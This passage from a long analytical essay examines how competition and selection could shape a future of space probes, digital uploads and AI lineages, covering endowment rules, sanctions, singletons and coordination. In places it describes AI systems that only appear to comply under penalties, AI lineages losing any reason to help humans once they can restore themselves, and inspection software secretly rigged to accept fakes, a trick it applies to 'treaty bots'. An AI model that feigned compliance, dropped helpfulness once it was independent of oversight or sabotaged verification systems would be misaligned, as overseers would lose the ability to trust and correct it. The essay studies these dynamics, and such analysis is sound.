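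Shulman's proposal partly avoids this problem. The probes could leave with only an instruction to obey later orders, which would follow behind the front. The Eudaimonians could then race immediately and settle their disagreements on the way. However, they would have to protect those orders against forgery, since a rival who could forge such orders might gain whole galaxies without sending a fleet.

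Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay for probes whose benefits were so distant. The same objection applies to the Locusts, since launching the first probes would take an enormous effort and few people would support expansion for its own sake. Probes with a purpose could also offer their builders something sooner, such as scientific information or a protective buffer against aliens. A few fanatics could still build Locusts, but only if the fanatics had great wealth or the probes were very cheap.

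### Can values stay fixed during the race?

Shulman's plan works only if the probes still carry their original instructions when the race ends. Selection during the race would do almost nothing to preserve those instructions. Colonists who began building concert halls too early would fall behind, but colonists who had forgotten they were supposed to stop racing would look exactly like loyal ones until the race ended.

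Selection would do little to spread colonies that had lost the instructions, because the loss would make them only a trillionth faster. Most of the danger would therefore come from changes during copying or learning. If one colony in a million lost its instructions in each generation, about 1 per cent would have lost them after 10,000 generations. Error-correcting codes should make accidental losses far rarer than that.

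Learning is a greater threat to the probes' values, since the probes must be intelligent and would operate for billions of years. Starting each colony from the original program would limit the drift, and the colonies would lose little by doing so if technology had stopped improving, as Hanson assumes. If technology were still improving, lineages that cared less about preserving their values could gain an advantage. Carlsmith points out that they save whatever others spend on preventing value drift.

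Even small precautions could lose the Eudaimonians territory in such a close race. Suppose they spend an extra hour at every stop checking that their values are intact. If they stop once every million light-years, they lose a little over a year across 10 billion light-years, and their share at that distance falls to about 44 per cent. If they stop every 100,000 light-years, they lose more than 11 years and the Locusts overtake them everywhere. They would do better to run the checks in flight, when the probes have plenty of spare time.

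### How much would the race burn?

Even if the Eudaimonians kept half the territory, they might find little of value left in it. Carlsmith describes Locusts who burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hesitate to do. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would initially match any sacrifice that noticeably increased their speed, because early gains could win them many more galaxies later. They would stop near the end of the race, when few galaxies were left to claim. When they stop matters because about half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

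In a recent exchange about Hanson's argument, Wei Dai used a simple game to show how wasteful such competition could be. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each can burn any part of its holdings, and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A does best when b/(a + b)² = 1. Since the players are in the same position, both burn the same amount, so a = b = 0.25. Each destroys half of what it had and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, when splitting the new galaxy peacefully would have left each with a whole one. By the same reasoning, ten equal players would burn 90 per cent of the first galaxy between them.

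The game assumes that burning more resources always brings a greater gain, but this may not be physically possible. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99 per cent, and shortens a journey of 1,000 light-years by only nine years. Reaching 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and saves less than one additional year. Dust also does more damage at higher speeds.

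Racers might keep spending energy despite diminishing returns, as long as they had any available, because even a one-year lead wins the oasis. The more important limit may be how quickly they can release that energy. Colonists who stayed at a Sun-like star for 1,000 years and used all its light would consume about a ten-millionth of what it emits in its lifetime, leaving the rest for whoever stayed behind.

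Wei Dai objected that advanced colonists might convert matter directly into energy, for example by feeding it to small black holes, and so use up a star much faster than it burns naturally. They could also use the energy to build more ships, or warships, instead of travelling faster. Nobody knows whether such ways of converting matter would work. If they do, the racing colonists could consume most of what they reach. Otherwise, they might use only a tiny fraction of each star.

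The number of rounds of selection is also uncertain. In Hanson's 2008 essay, no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably without stopping, so colonists have to stop often. Recent critics think that probes might need only one or two flights to reach any star in our galaxy. Small differences in speed would then have too few generations to accumulate within the galaxy, although a large difference could still decide the outcome in a single round. Travel between galaxies might involve more stops, and so more rounds of selection.

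### Holding what they win

Racing first is useful only if the winners can keep their territory. Hanson's assumption that defence takes few resources therefore supports Shulman's plan as well as his own account of the settlers. The usual argument for it is that an attacker must cross an enormous distance, while a defender already has a star's resources at hand. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage, but noted that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. If attack took fewer resources than defence, owners would have to keep building weapons for as long as they had dangerous neighbours.

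Some plans could succeed even if defence took many resources. Shulman pointed out that colonists who feared an attack could use their resources quickly on computation instead of saving them for trillions of years. They would lose the advantages of waiting, such as more efficient computing in a colder universe, but could still create many happy lives before attackers arrived.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, develops a more general version of the idea that good values need not be a handicap. Suppose that AI systems hostile to human aims control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If humans can imitate any strategy those systems use, they might hope to end up with at least 99 per cent of the long-run influence. The Eudaimonians do much the same when they copy the Locusts' methods of travel.

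Wei Dai has argued that this symmetry fails when competition can destroy what the rivals are competing for. In one of his examples, A and B have equally good weapons. Both value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0. A moves first. An attack gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both sides. If neither attacks, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

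If A waits, B will attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to B and waiting only 1.5. For A, waiting is therefore worth 1.2, attacking first 1.8, and surrendering 2, so A surrenders. A loses because it would rather see B win than risk destroying everything, and it cannot imitate B's strategy without giving up that preference.

The Eudaimonians might be in a similar position if the Locusts threatened to burn a galaxy that both wanted. How often this happened would depend on who else was in the race. Carlsmith distinguishes races that every participant would prefer to avoid from conflicts with agents who want the burning itself. Colonists who want to use galaxies, whether for music or for making paperclips, would all gain from agreeing before departure to travel more slowly and waste less. Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, and a few of them could make slowing down too risky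 for everyone else.

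## Moral norms and restraint in copying

Uploads could adopt a norm of restraint about copying, much as colonists could agree to travel slowly. Secure ownership alone does not limit copying, because anyone who can pay for a computer may run a copy on it, even if millions of others are doing the same and wages are falling towards subsistence. If nearly everybody thought it wrong to create copies with poor prospects, the population might grow more slowly without anyone giving up property.

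How well this would work depends on why agents follow the norm. They follow a voluntary norm out of conviction, since doing so puts them at a disadvantage and nobody rewards those who follow it or punishes those who don't. An enforced norm comes with rewards or punishments that change which behaviour benefits an agent. A built-in norm is part of an agent's design, so neither the agent nor its copies can give it up.

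### A rule that every copy needs an endowment

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would soon restrict reproduction to protect their welfare systems. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or the government might issue a limited number of permits. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for these humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. They also suggest requiring anyone who copies themselves to share their voting power with the copies.

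Bostrom and Shulman add another reason for regulation in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). Parents usually care whether their children will have good lives, but a company or state that creates minds for profit may not. Rules must therefore prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively and write that they are not ready to endorse them officially.

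Under a strict form of the bond, nobody may create a copy without endowing it for life. In the earlier example, 20,000 units invested at 5 per cent paid a computer's rent of 1,000 a year. If rents rose by 1 per cent a year, the endowment would have to be 1,000/(0.05 − 0.01), or 25,000. If they rose by 5 per cent or more, no sum would be enough, and the creator would have to give the copy its own computer and power supply.

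The population would still grow even if every upload obeyed this rule. An upload whose endowment pays its rent and who earns 5,000 a year could save enough to endow a copy in four years, so the population could double every four years at first. But growth would slow as wages fell, and no copy would have to find work to keep running.

### When one lineage in a hundred breaks the rule

Suppose that 99 lineages follow the rule voluntarily, while one lineage of the same size pays only the first year's rent for each new copy instead of endowing it. Each copy in that lineage earns 5,000 a year, which covers its own rent and the first year's rent of four more copies. The rule-breaking lineage multiplies by five every year, while the others grow by about 19 per cent. After a little over three years, the rule-breakers outnumber all the other lineages combined. After four years, if wages have not fallen,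 they make up three quarters of a population eight times its original size.

Wages would fall as the population grew, and once they fell to 1,000, copies without endowments could not afford to start more copies. The uploads that followed the rule could keep running, and could accept wages too low for their rivals to live on. They would have lost most of their share of the population but much less of their share of resources. The rule would still have failed, because most uploads would be living at subsistence with no reserves.

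Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents from rivals who multiply faster. One is to stop such rivals from arising, and built-in norms are an attempt to do this. The other is to change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents reproduce best, which enforcement could achieve.

### A simulation of users who imitate success

Voluntary norms might also spread by example, since people can adopt a norm from someone who isn't their ancestor. But if people mostly imitate those who are doing well, a norm that leaves its followers worse off will be less likely to spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of imitation among 512 users of AI assistants.

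Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a fixed strategy for each assistant. The model first described the strategy in words and then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a "collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a "selfish" one. The assistants played in groups of either 4 or 64. They could not communicate, and they received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

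The researchers used three social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and all players share them equally. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with two units, but a contributor's own unit returns only half a unit to it in a group of 4, and about 0.03 in a group of 64.
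- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute also keep a unit of their own.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back. Restrained harvesting can continue indefinitely, but if everyone harvests heavily in a single round at full stock, the resource is gone for good.

Each game lasted 20 rounds. After four games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and sometimes adopted that user's model and attitude. The probability of switching was 50 per cent if the two had done equally well, and rose towards 73 per cent as the other user's advantage grew. Users also occasionally changed their model or attitude at random. The researchers ran each version 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

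The table shows the percentage of users who ended up with the collective attitude, and welfare on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

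Willis and colleagues think cooperation did better in small groups because some of those groups consisted entirely of collective users, who then earned more than users in other groups. If half the population is collective, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of having no selfish members. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

Strategies labelled "selfish" behaved quite differently across models. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies achieved fairly high welfare even when every player used them, while GPT's produced nearly the worst possible result. The strength of imitation also affected the results, but larger groups still had a greater risk of bad outcomes.

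These simulation results depend on the models and settings that the researchers chose. The games had no reputations, contracts or punishments, so they test a voluntary norm reasonably well but are a poor guide to what institutions could achieve. The results for large groups are the relevant ones for the endowment rule, because an upload that refrains from copying helps keep wages up for everybody in its profession and gets only a tiny share of the benefit itself.

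The simulation was in one respect more favorable to restraint than a population of free replicators would be, because the number of users was fixed and they could not invest their winnings. Among replicators that control their own copying, a successful strategy could spread by producing more agents as well as by being imitated.

### How strict sanctions would have to be

Suppose next that at the end of each year inspectors find and shut down a fixed share of the copies without endowments. With wages at 5,000, the rule-breaking lineage multiplies by five before each inspection. The table shows how long that lineage would take to outnumber the other 99.

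| Share shut down each year | Yearly growth factor after inspection | Years until rule-breakers are a majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 | 6 |
| 70 per cent | 1.5 | 20 |
| 80 per cent | 1 | Never |

Inspectors would have to shut down about 76 per cent of rule-breakers a year to prevent the outcome, since lower rates would only delay it. Enforcement becomes easier as wages fall, because rule-breakers can then afford fewer copies. At wages of 2,000, shutting down 46 per cent a year would be enough. But if rule-breakers could double their numbers every day, inspectors would have to shut down about half of them daily.

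Shutting down a copy punishes someone who did not choose to exist without an endowment, so punishing the creator would be fairer. A creator who pays only the first year's rent saves 19,000 units per copy. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine must exceed 38,000 to make the offence unprofitable, and many offenders will not have that much. Requiring the bond in advance avoids this problem. The law could forbid computer owners to run any copy without proof of an endowment.

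Such a law would require inspections of private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect a machine, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. They also consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them. For superorganisms, whose members might not fear personal punishment, they suggest directing sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members.

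### Helping humans as insurance

Rewards, like punishments, can support a norm. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft, November 2026), Lo and Zhao prove that selection among AI systems can favour helping humans if humans rescue helpful systems after failures. This holds even though helping uses resources that a system could have spent on copying itself.

In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a program, and a lineage is all the instances that share a policy. The policy is a number f, the probability that an instance helps humans in a given generation. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts about three months to a year.

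In a normal generation, an instance that does not help leaves m copies and one that helps leaves m(1 − c), so c is the fraction of its copies that an instance gives up by helping. With probability p in each generation, a failure such as a flaw in the program or a power cut instead hits every instance at once. The lineage can then restore A copies per instance by itself, and humans provide another H copies for each instance they choose to restore. They choose helpful instances with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately humans target their help.

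A lineage's long-run growth rate is

p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

The formula contains logarithms because growth compounds, as it does under the Kelly rule. One near-total loss can therefore cancel the gains of many good generations. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but without the protection that helping provides, it may lose almost everything in the first shared failure.

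If humans target better than chance and offer no rewards in normal times, the value of f that makes a lineage grow fastest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1).

The best policy is never to help when this expression is negative and always to help when it exceeds 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the amount a helper gives up. The next term accounts for human assistance that mistakenly goes to unhelpful instances, and the last accounts for the lineage's ability to recover on its own.

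### The two thresholds in numbers

If failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping reduces an instance's copies by 10 per cent, f* is 0.2 when humans target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself at all. The lineage gives up 2 per cent of its copies in normal generations, and in return humans restore a fifth of its instances after a failure.

When targeting is 90 per cent accurate, f* falls below 0.08. Below about 85.5 per cent accuracy, it is zero because unhelpful instances receive so much assistance that helping is no longer worthwhile. Self-sufficiency can also reduce f* to zero. Even with perfect targeting, this happens once the lineage can restore itself about 20 per cent as well as humans can. At 90 per cent accuracy, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent.

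Selection for helping could also be very slow. At 90 per cent accuracy, a lineage with the best policy grows only about 0.2 per cent faster per generation than one that never helps. By Lo and Zhao's formula, such a lineage starting at a hundredth of its rival's size would need more than 2,200 generations on average to catch up, or over 550 years at four generations a year. With perfect targeting, a lineage that never helped and could not restore itself would disappear in the first failure, after 50 generations on average.

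A lineage benefits from mixing helping and not helping only if its instances act independently, so that some have helped when a failure comes. If all its instances always acted alike, the best policy would be either always to help or never to help. In the numerical case without self-restoration, such a lineage should always help if human accuracy exceeds about 99.4 per cent and never help otherwise. Superorganisms of closely coordinated copies might therefore be either much more or much less helpful than the main result implies.

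Rewards in normal times are a more direct way to favour helping. Suppose humans give extra resources to instances they judge helpful, worth a fraction B of what an instance normally earns. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours always helping if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

When rewards are targeted with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough to offset a cost of 10 per cent. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. Punishment is less reliable because, as Lo and Zhao find, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

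These results are theorems, so they hold wherever their assumptions do, but the numbers are only examples. Lo and Zhao say the parameters are hard to estimate and do not present the thresholds as forecasts. In their model, "helping" refers only to behaviour, so a lineage might help because it cares about humans or because its designers happened to give it a policy that humans reward.

### How dependence on humans could end

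A lineage might spend resources on self-repair instead of on helping. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans target with 95 per cent accuracy and helping uses 10 per cent of resources, so each unit spent on helping yields nine units of restoration after a failure. As long as self-repair yields less than that, selection favours some helping. Once self-repair yields more, the fastest-growing lineages stop helping altogether and spend their resources on self-repair, so a small improvement in technology could suddenly change which behaviour selection favours.

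Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share falls as the population grows. A lineage that can restore itself only 1 per cent as well as humans can today would pass the 20 per cent limit after the population grew about twentyfold. If the population can keep growing without human help, Lo and Zhao prove that selection for helping eventually disappears for good.

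Without targeted assistance, helping becomes a voluntary norm that puts helpers at a reproductive disadvantage. Suppose that helping reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 5 per cent in each generation, and that 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If failures are rare and humans restore helpful and unhelpful instances alike, then within one human generation a lineage that always helps will shrink to about 8 per cent of its starting size relative to one that never does. This will happen even if people once controlled AI development and made sure that every system was helpful. Control can change which lineages are common at the start, but once it ends, only continued rewards will stop the helpful ones from declining relative to the others.

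### Who pays for the checking?

Targeting takes effort, because somebody has to find out which systems have been helpful. Lo and Zhao treat this effort as another trait under selection. Some humans in their model make the effort to target their assistance, while others assist at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the humans who target gain nothing extra for their effort, and their share of the population falls towards zero. Targeting is therefore a public good, as the survival of eudaemonic life was in Bostrom's argument.

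The decline in targeting can end selection for helping well before everyone has stopped targeting. In the numerical case above, with no self-restoration, selection no longer favours any helping once average accuracy falls below 85.5 per cent. This happens when fewer than 71 per cent of humans target perfectly and the rest choose at random.

If those who target receive some of the benefits privately, the outcome can depend on how many people target at the start. Below a critical number, AI systems help so little that targeting isn't worthwhile, and it dies out. Above that number, more targeting makes AI systems more helpful, which makes targeting more rewarding, and it can spread to everyone. Lo and Zhao add that even when selection continues to favour some helping, there may be too little to sustain the human population.

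The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people inherit their willingness to target from their parents. That process would take many generations, and governments could respond by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors. But free-riding can also spread quickly without inheritance. For example, a company could stop checking its AI systems this year because its competitors have stopped.

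Free-riding would weaken enforcement of the endowment rule too, though slowly. Suppose some law-abiding lineages contribute 2 per cent of their wages to pay for inspections and others contribute nothing. The contributors take 4.08 years to endow a copy instead of four, so they complete 49 doublings while the others complete 50. Breaking the rule gave a far greater advantage than free-riding does, so a society might have time to make contributions compulsory even if it had no time to persuade rule-breakers.

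### What carries over to free replicators

The mathematics of Lo and Zhao's model still works if those who restore AI systems are not human. Uploads that kept backups of one another could agree to restore only lineages that endowed their copies. This works only if a lineage cannot recover alone and the others can tell whether it has kept the rule.

But insurance can support a norm only if the norm reduces growth little compared with the risk. When wages are 5,000, a lineage that follows the endowment rule multiplies by about 1.19 a year instead of 5, so it ends each year with 76 per cent fewer members than it could have had. If a shared failure occurred in one year in 50, the best policy under Lo and Zhao's formula would be to follow the rule only 2.6 per cent of the time, even with perfect targeting and no self-restoration. Always following the rule would be best only if failures occurred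 in at least about three years out of four.

A probe that can repair itself at a distant star does not need rescue, so promising to restore it would give it no reason to help others. The same is true of an AI program that owns its computers, generates its own electricity and keeps its own backups. Such agents might still want to trade, and refusing to trade with rule-breakers could be an effective sanction, though it would become less effective as agents got better at supplying themselves.

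### Norms that agents cannot drop

Sanctions would be unnecessary if agents could not break the rule. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the norms that protect humans and animals, including when they design their successors. Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement and pass on their commitment by exact copying. Two parties that distrust each other might build one together. Or the less capable party could design it and the more capable one inspect it, which makes it harder for either to hide a function in it.

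If every lineage had an unbreakable endowment rule, no copy would lack an endowment. But if one lineage in a hundred lacked the rule, and the others could not impose it on that lineage, the result would be the same as with a voluntary norm. Even if only one agent in a million lacked the rule, its lineage could outnumber the rest in less than ten years if wages held up and there were enough computers.

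A built-in norm therefore has to govern how agents treat rule-breakers as well as how they copy themselves. If the owners of 99 per cent of all computers were unable to run a copy without an endowment, a rule-breaking lineage could fill only the remaining 1 per cent, unless it could buy or build more machines. The owners would also have to refuse to sell it computers, the parts to make them, or enough energy to run them. This might work well for uploads and AI programs while law-abiding owners control the factories and power stations. Rule-breaking nanodevices would be harder to contain, since they need no factories.

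The rule is also hard to define. An agent that had to pay to copy itself might make a slightly different program and claim it was not a copy. It might also give the copy an endowment and then charge it exorbitant rent. Rigid wording would leave such loopholes open, but an agent with enough judgement to close them could also reinterpret the rule, and its judgement might change as it learned.

Engineers could build norms into new AI programs more easily than into uploads, whose minds begin as copies of people who may not share those norms. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives. But they warn that consent is a poor safeguard when an AI's creators have engineered that consent, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. An endowment would protect such copies from destitution but would not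 give them the freedom to object.

Built-in norms have a great advantage over sanctions because they can travel with a probe to places no inspector can reach. They would restrain copying there only if every probe carried them and could recognise and resist probes that did not. A single builder who left them out could launch a lineage that multiplied without restraint and might be too far away to catch by the time anyone noticed.

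## Whether only a world authority could stop selection

A rule against unrestrained copying can fail if even one builder escapes it, so it seems to need an authority that nobody can escape. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom concludes from five premises that only a singleton could control evolution.

1. If nobody interferes, agents that spend nothing on friendship, art or play outgrow eudaemonic agents.
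2. Trying to prevent such agents from arising is not enough.
3. A government can change which agents prosper by using taxes, subsidies or bans.
4. A government that does this grows more slowly than governments that do not.
5. Governments that grow more slowly eventually lose out to the others, so selection returns one level up.

A singleton has no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its taxes and bans in place indefinitely.

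Premise 2 is plausible because some people would want to multiply as fast as possible from the start. In terms of Price's equation, premise 3 means that a tax can change the covariance between an agent's values and the growth of its wealth. A large enough tax brings the covariance to zero or reverses its sign.

### A tax in one of two states

Suppose states A and B start with equal wealth. In each, eudaemonic agents own half the wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year. Automated firms, which produce efficiently but create nothing valuable for its own sake, own the other half and increase it by 3 per cent a year. B does not interfere. Each year, A takes 0.5 per cent of the firms' wealth and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, so both groups grow by 2.5 per cent and the eudaemonic share within A stays at 50 per cent.

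| Years | A's wealth as a share of B's | Eudaemonic share within B | Eudaemonic share of both states' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 per cent | 27 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 200 | 66 per cent | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 500 | 17 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1.5 per cent | 0.006 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

A does not fall behind B at first, because the tax moves wealth without destroying any. B later pulls ahead as the faster-growing firms come to own more of its economy. Even after 1,000 years, the eudaemonic share of the total is over a hundred times what it would have been without the tax.

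If A banned the firms and gave all their wealth to eudaemonic agents, its whole economy would grow by 2 per cent a year. After 200 years, eudaemonic agents would own 30 per cent of the two states' wealth, slightly more than with the tax. After 1,000 years they would own only 0.02 per cent.

A state that uses such transfers to hold its eudaemonic share at a fraction e grows by 3 − e per cent a year. A lower target can therefore leave eudaemonic agents with more in the long run. If they had started with 10 per cent of the wealth in each state and A had kept them at that share, A would still be 42 per cent as rich as B after 1,000 years, and eudaemonic agents would own 3 per cent of the two states' combined wealth.

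These figures assume that the firms stay where they are. A firm made of software could copy itself to B and close its offices in A, leaving A with nothing to tax. A subsidy would also create its own selection pressure. If A paid every agent that wrote poetry, the agents that produced qualifying poems most cheaply would do best, whether or not they cared about poetry.

### What falling behind means

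Premise 4 does not hold for every tax. A state that taxes pollution or punishes hidden crimes may grow faster, because polluters and criminals were making everybody else poorer. Bostrom's argument requires the premise only for taxes on agents that are productive but joyless, and it is much more plausible in that case.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. After 1,000 years, state A is about 50 billion times as rich as when it started, and half of that wealth belongs to eudaemonic agents. B's greater wealth harms them only if B uses it to conquer A, buy up A's property or claim resources that A would otherwise have had.

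The spread of farming is one clear case of selection between societies. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2025) explains that farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen to live like that. But a band that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming. Assadi calls the future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well.

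Modern states seem to have more freedom. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and their rivals have not displaced them. Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. People with incomes far above subsistence can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so quickly that no set of institutions can take over before different ones become advantageous. Both protections would weaken if growth and invention stopped.

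### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation and the allocation of land. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton might enforce only a few background rules and otherwise leave its inhabitants to pursue their own goals.

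Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code as a world authority. Agents who follow such a code might favor one another, and once enough did, everyone else would benefit from joining. This could work only if followers could recognize one another.

Defining a singleton this broadly makes the claim that only a singleton can control evolution easier to defend but less informative. If every sufficiently effective treaty or moral code counts as a singleton, the claim comes close to saying that competition will stop shaping rival powers only if they stop competing. Assadi more usefully distinguishes three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a large advantage for defence over attack.

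### World government

States might hand over power voluntarily. At present, international bodies mostly rely on weak rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons. Such a body would become a world government if it could impose its decisions by force. A new ideology might also unite the world. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600 who expected either the Persians or the Byzantines to rule the Middle East would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

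Conquest is another route to a world authority. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. That would require a larger lead than Britain had. Britain outgrew the rest of the world by a factor of about 17, which would raise a share of 15 per cent to about 76. Reaching 95 per cent would require a factor of more than 100.

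Even 95 per cent of the world's wealth might not be enough to conquer the rest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to nation states and international alliances. Assadi mentions the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even if one did for a million years and then broke up, competition would still shape most of the Earth's habitable future.

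### Coordination among many powers

Competing parties sometimes restrain themselves without a higher authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Countries also cooperated to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

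Agreements between states are harder to keep because no court can enforce them. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Countries may also hide their strength, since revealing a weapon can make it easier to defeat.

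Technology might reduce both problems. Cryptography could allow a country to prove one fact about its forces without revealing others, and reliable lie detectors could show whether its leaders mean what they say. States could also deposit money that they lose if they break an agreement.

Suppose A and B both promise to tax their automated firms. If B secretly stopped taxing them and inspectors found out after ten years, B would be about 0.1 per cent richer than if it had kept its promise. Losing a deposit slightly larger than that gain would make the breach unprofitable. If inspectors took a century to find out, the deposit would have to be more than 12 per cent of B's wealth. Early detection therefore matters more than heavy penalties, though somebody must also hold the deposit where B cannot seize it.

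Tampering may be hard to detect when the parties build the inspection system together. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write software for checking dismantled nuclear weapons. The software had to look sound to expert judges but secretly accept fakes. The winning entry changed how many bytes of data the program analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A party might use similar tricks to sabotage the "treaty bots" that Bostrom and Shulman propose.

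Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because systems like today's neural networks may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Much political disagreement may be about facts that better research could settle, and people might converge on similar moral views as they reflected. Rich people may also see less reason to fight over additional wealth, but this depends on how quickly decision-makers lose interest in getting richer. Assadi notes that this is a fact about human psychology that could change. Selection for saving would tend to make them lose interest more slowly.

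### Territories that can ignore their rivals

If defence is much easier than attack, a territory can keep its way of life without anyone else's agreement. Before people could cross oceans, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers. In the very distant future, the expansion of space will likewise protect separate groups of galaxies from one another.

Distance and energy might protect colonists much sooner. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's prediction of endless war between colonies, considers a weapon that could scatter the stars of the Milky Way. The weapon would need as much energy as more than 3,000 Suns would release if their mass were completely converted to energy. The attack would take at least tens of millions of years, so the defenders would have plenty of time to prepare. These figures make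 destroying a galaxy implausible, but they are little evidence against the capture of a single star system, which a conqueror would usually prefer.

The same paper predicts that uploads will escape natural selection because they have no genes to pass on. Yet it also argues that an AI devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and would be more likely to fill the universe with its values. That contest would be selection in the sense relevant here, even though it involves no genes.

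A defensive advantage preserves whatever division of resources exists when it begins. If states A and B ran out of room to grow after 200 years and neither could take anything from the other, A's eudaemonic agents would keep 20 per cent of the total. If growth lasted 1,000 years, they would keep less than 1 per cent. The advantage would not help A in a race for unclaimed territory, and A's inhabitants might still sell what they owned to B.

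Each territory would also have to control selection among its own inhabitants. A strong defence therefore replaces one world authority with many local ones, each needing much the same powers within its territory.

### The probability that none of the three conditions holds

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage).

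Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each failure a probability of 50 per cent should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, they would need to be about 80 per cent confident that each condition in turn would hold. Assadi gives no estimates, but he thinks ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

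The formula gives a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. It also assumes that competition is certain to shape the future if all three conditions fail, but rival powers might grow at such similar rates, or lose their holdings so rarely, that the mix of values hardly changes. The possibility of human extinction would lower the estimate further.

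### Alliances made during a war

In Bostrom's account of a war over resources, eudaemonic agents might also escape selection by joining the winning side and holding their allies to a permanent agreement. If the winners then controlled everything, their alliance would be a singleton by his definition, although nobody had set out to create one.
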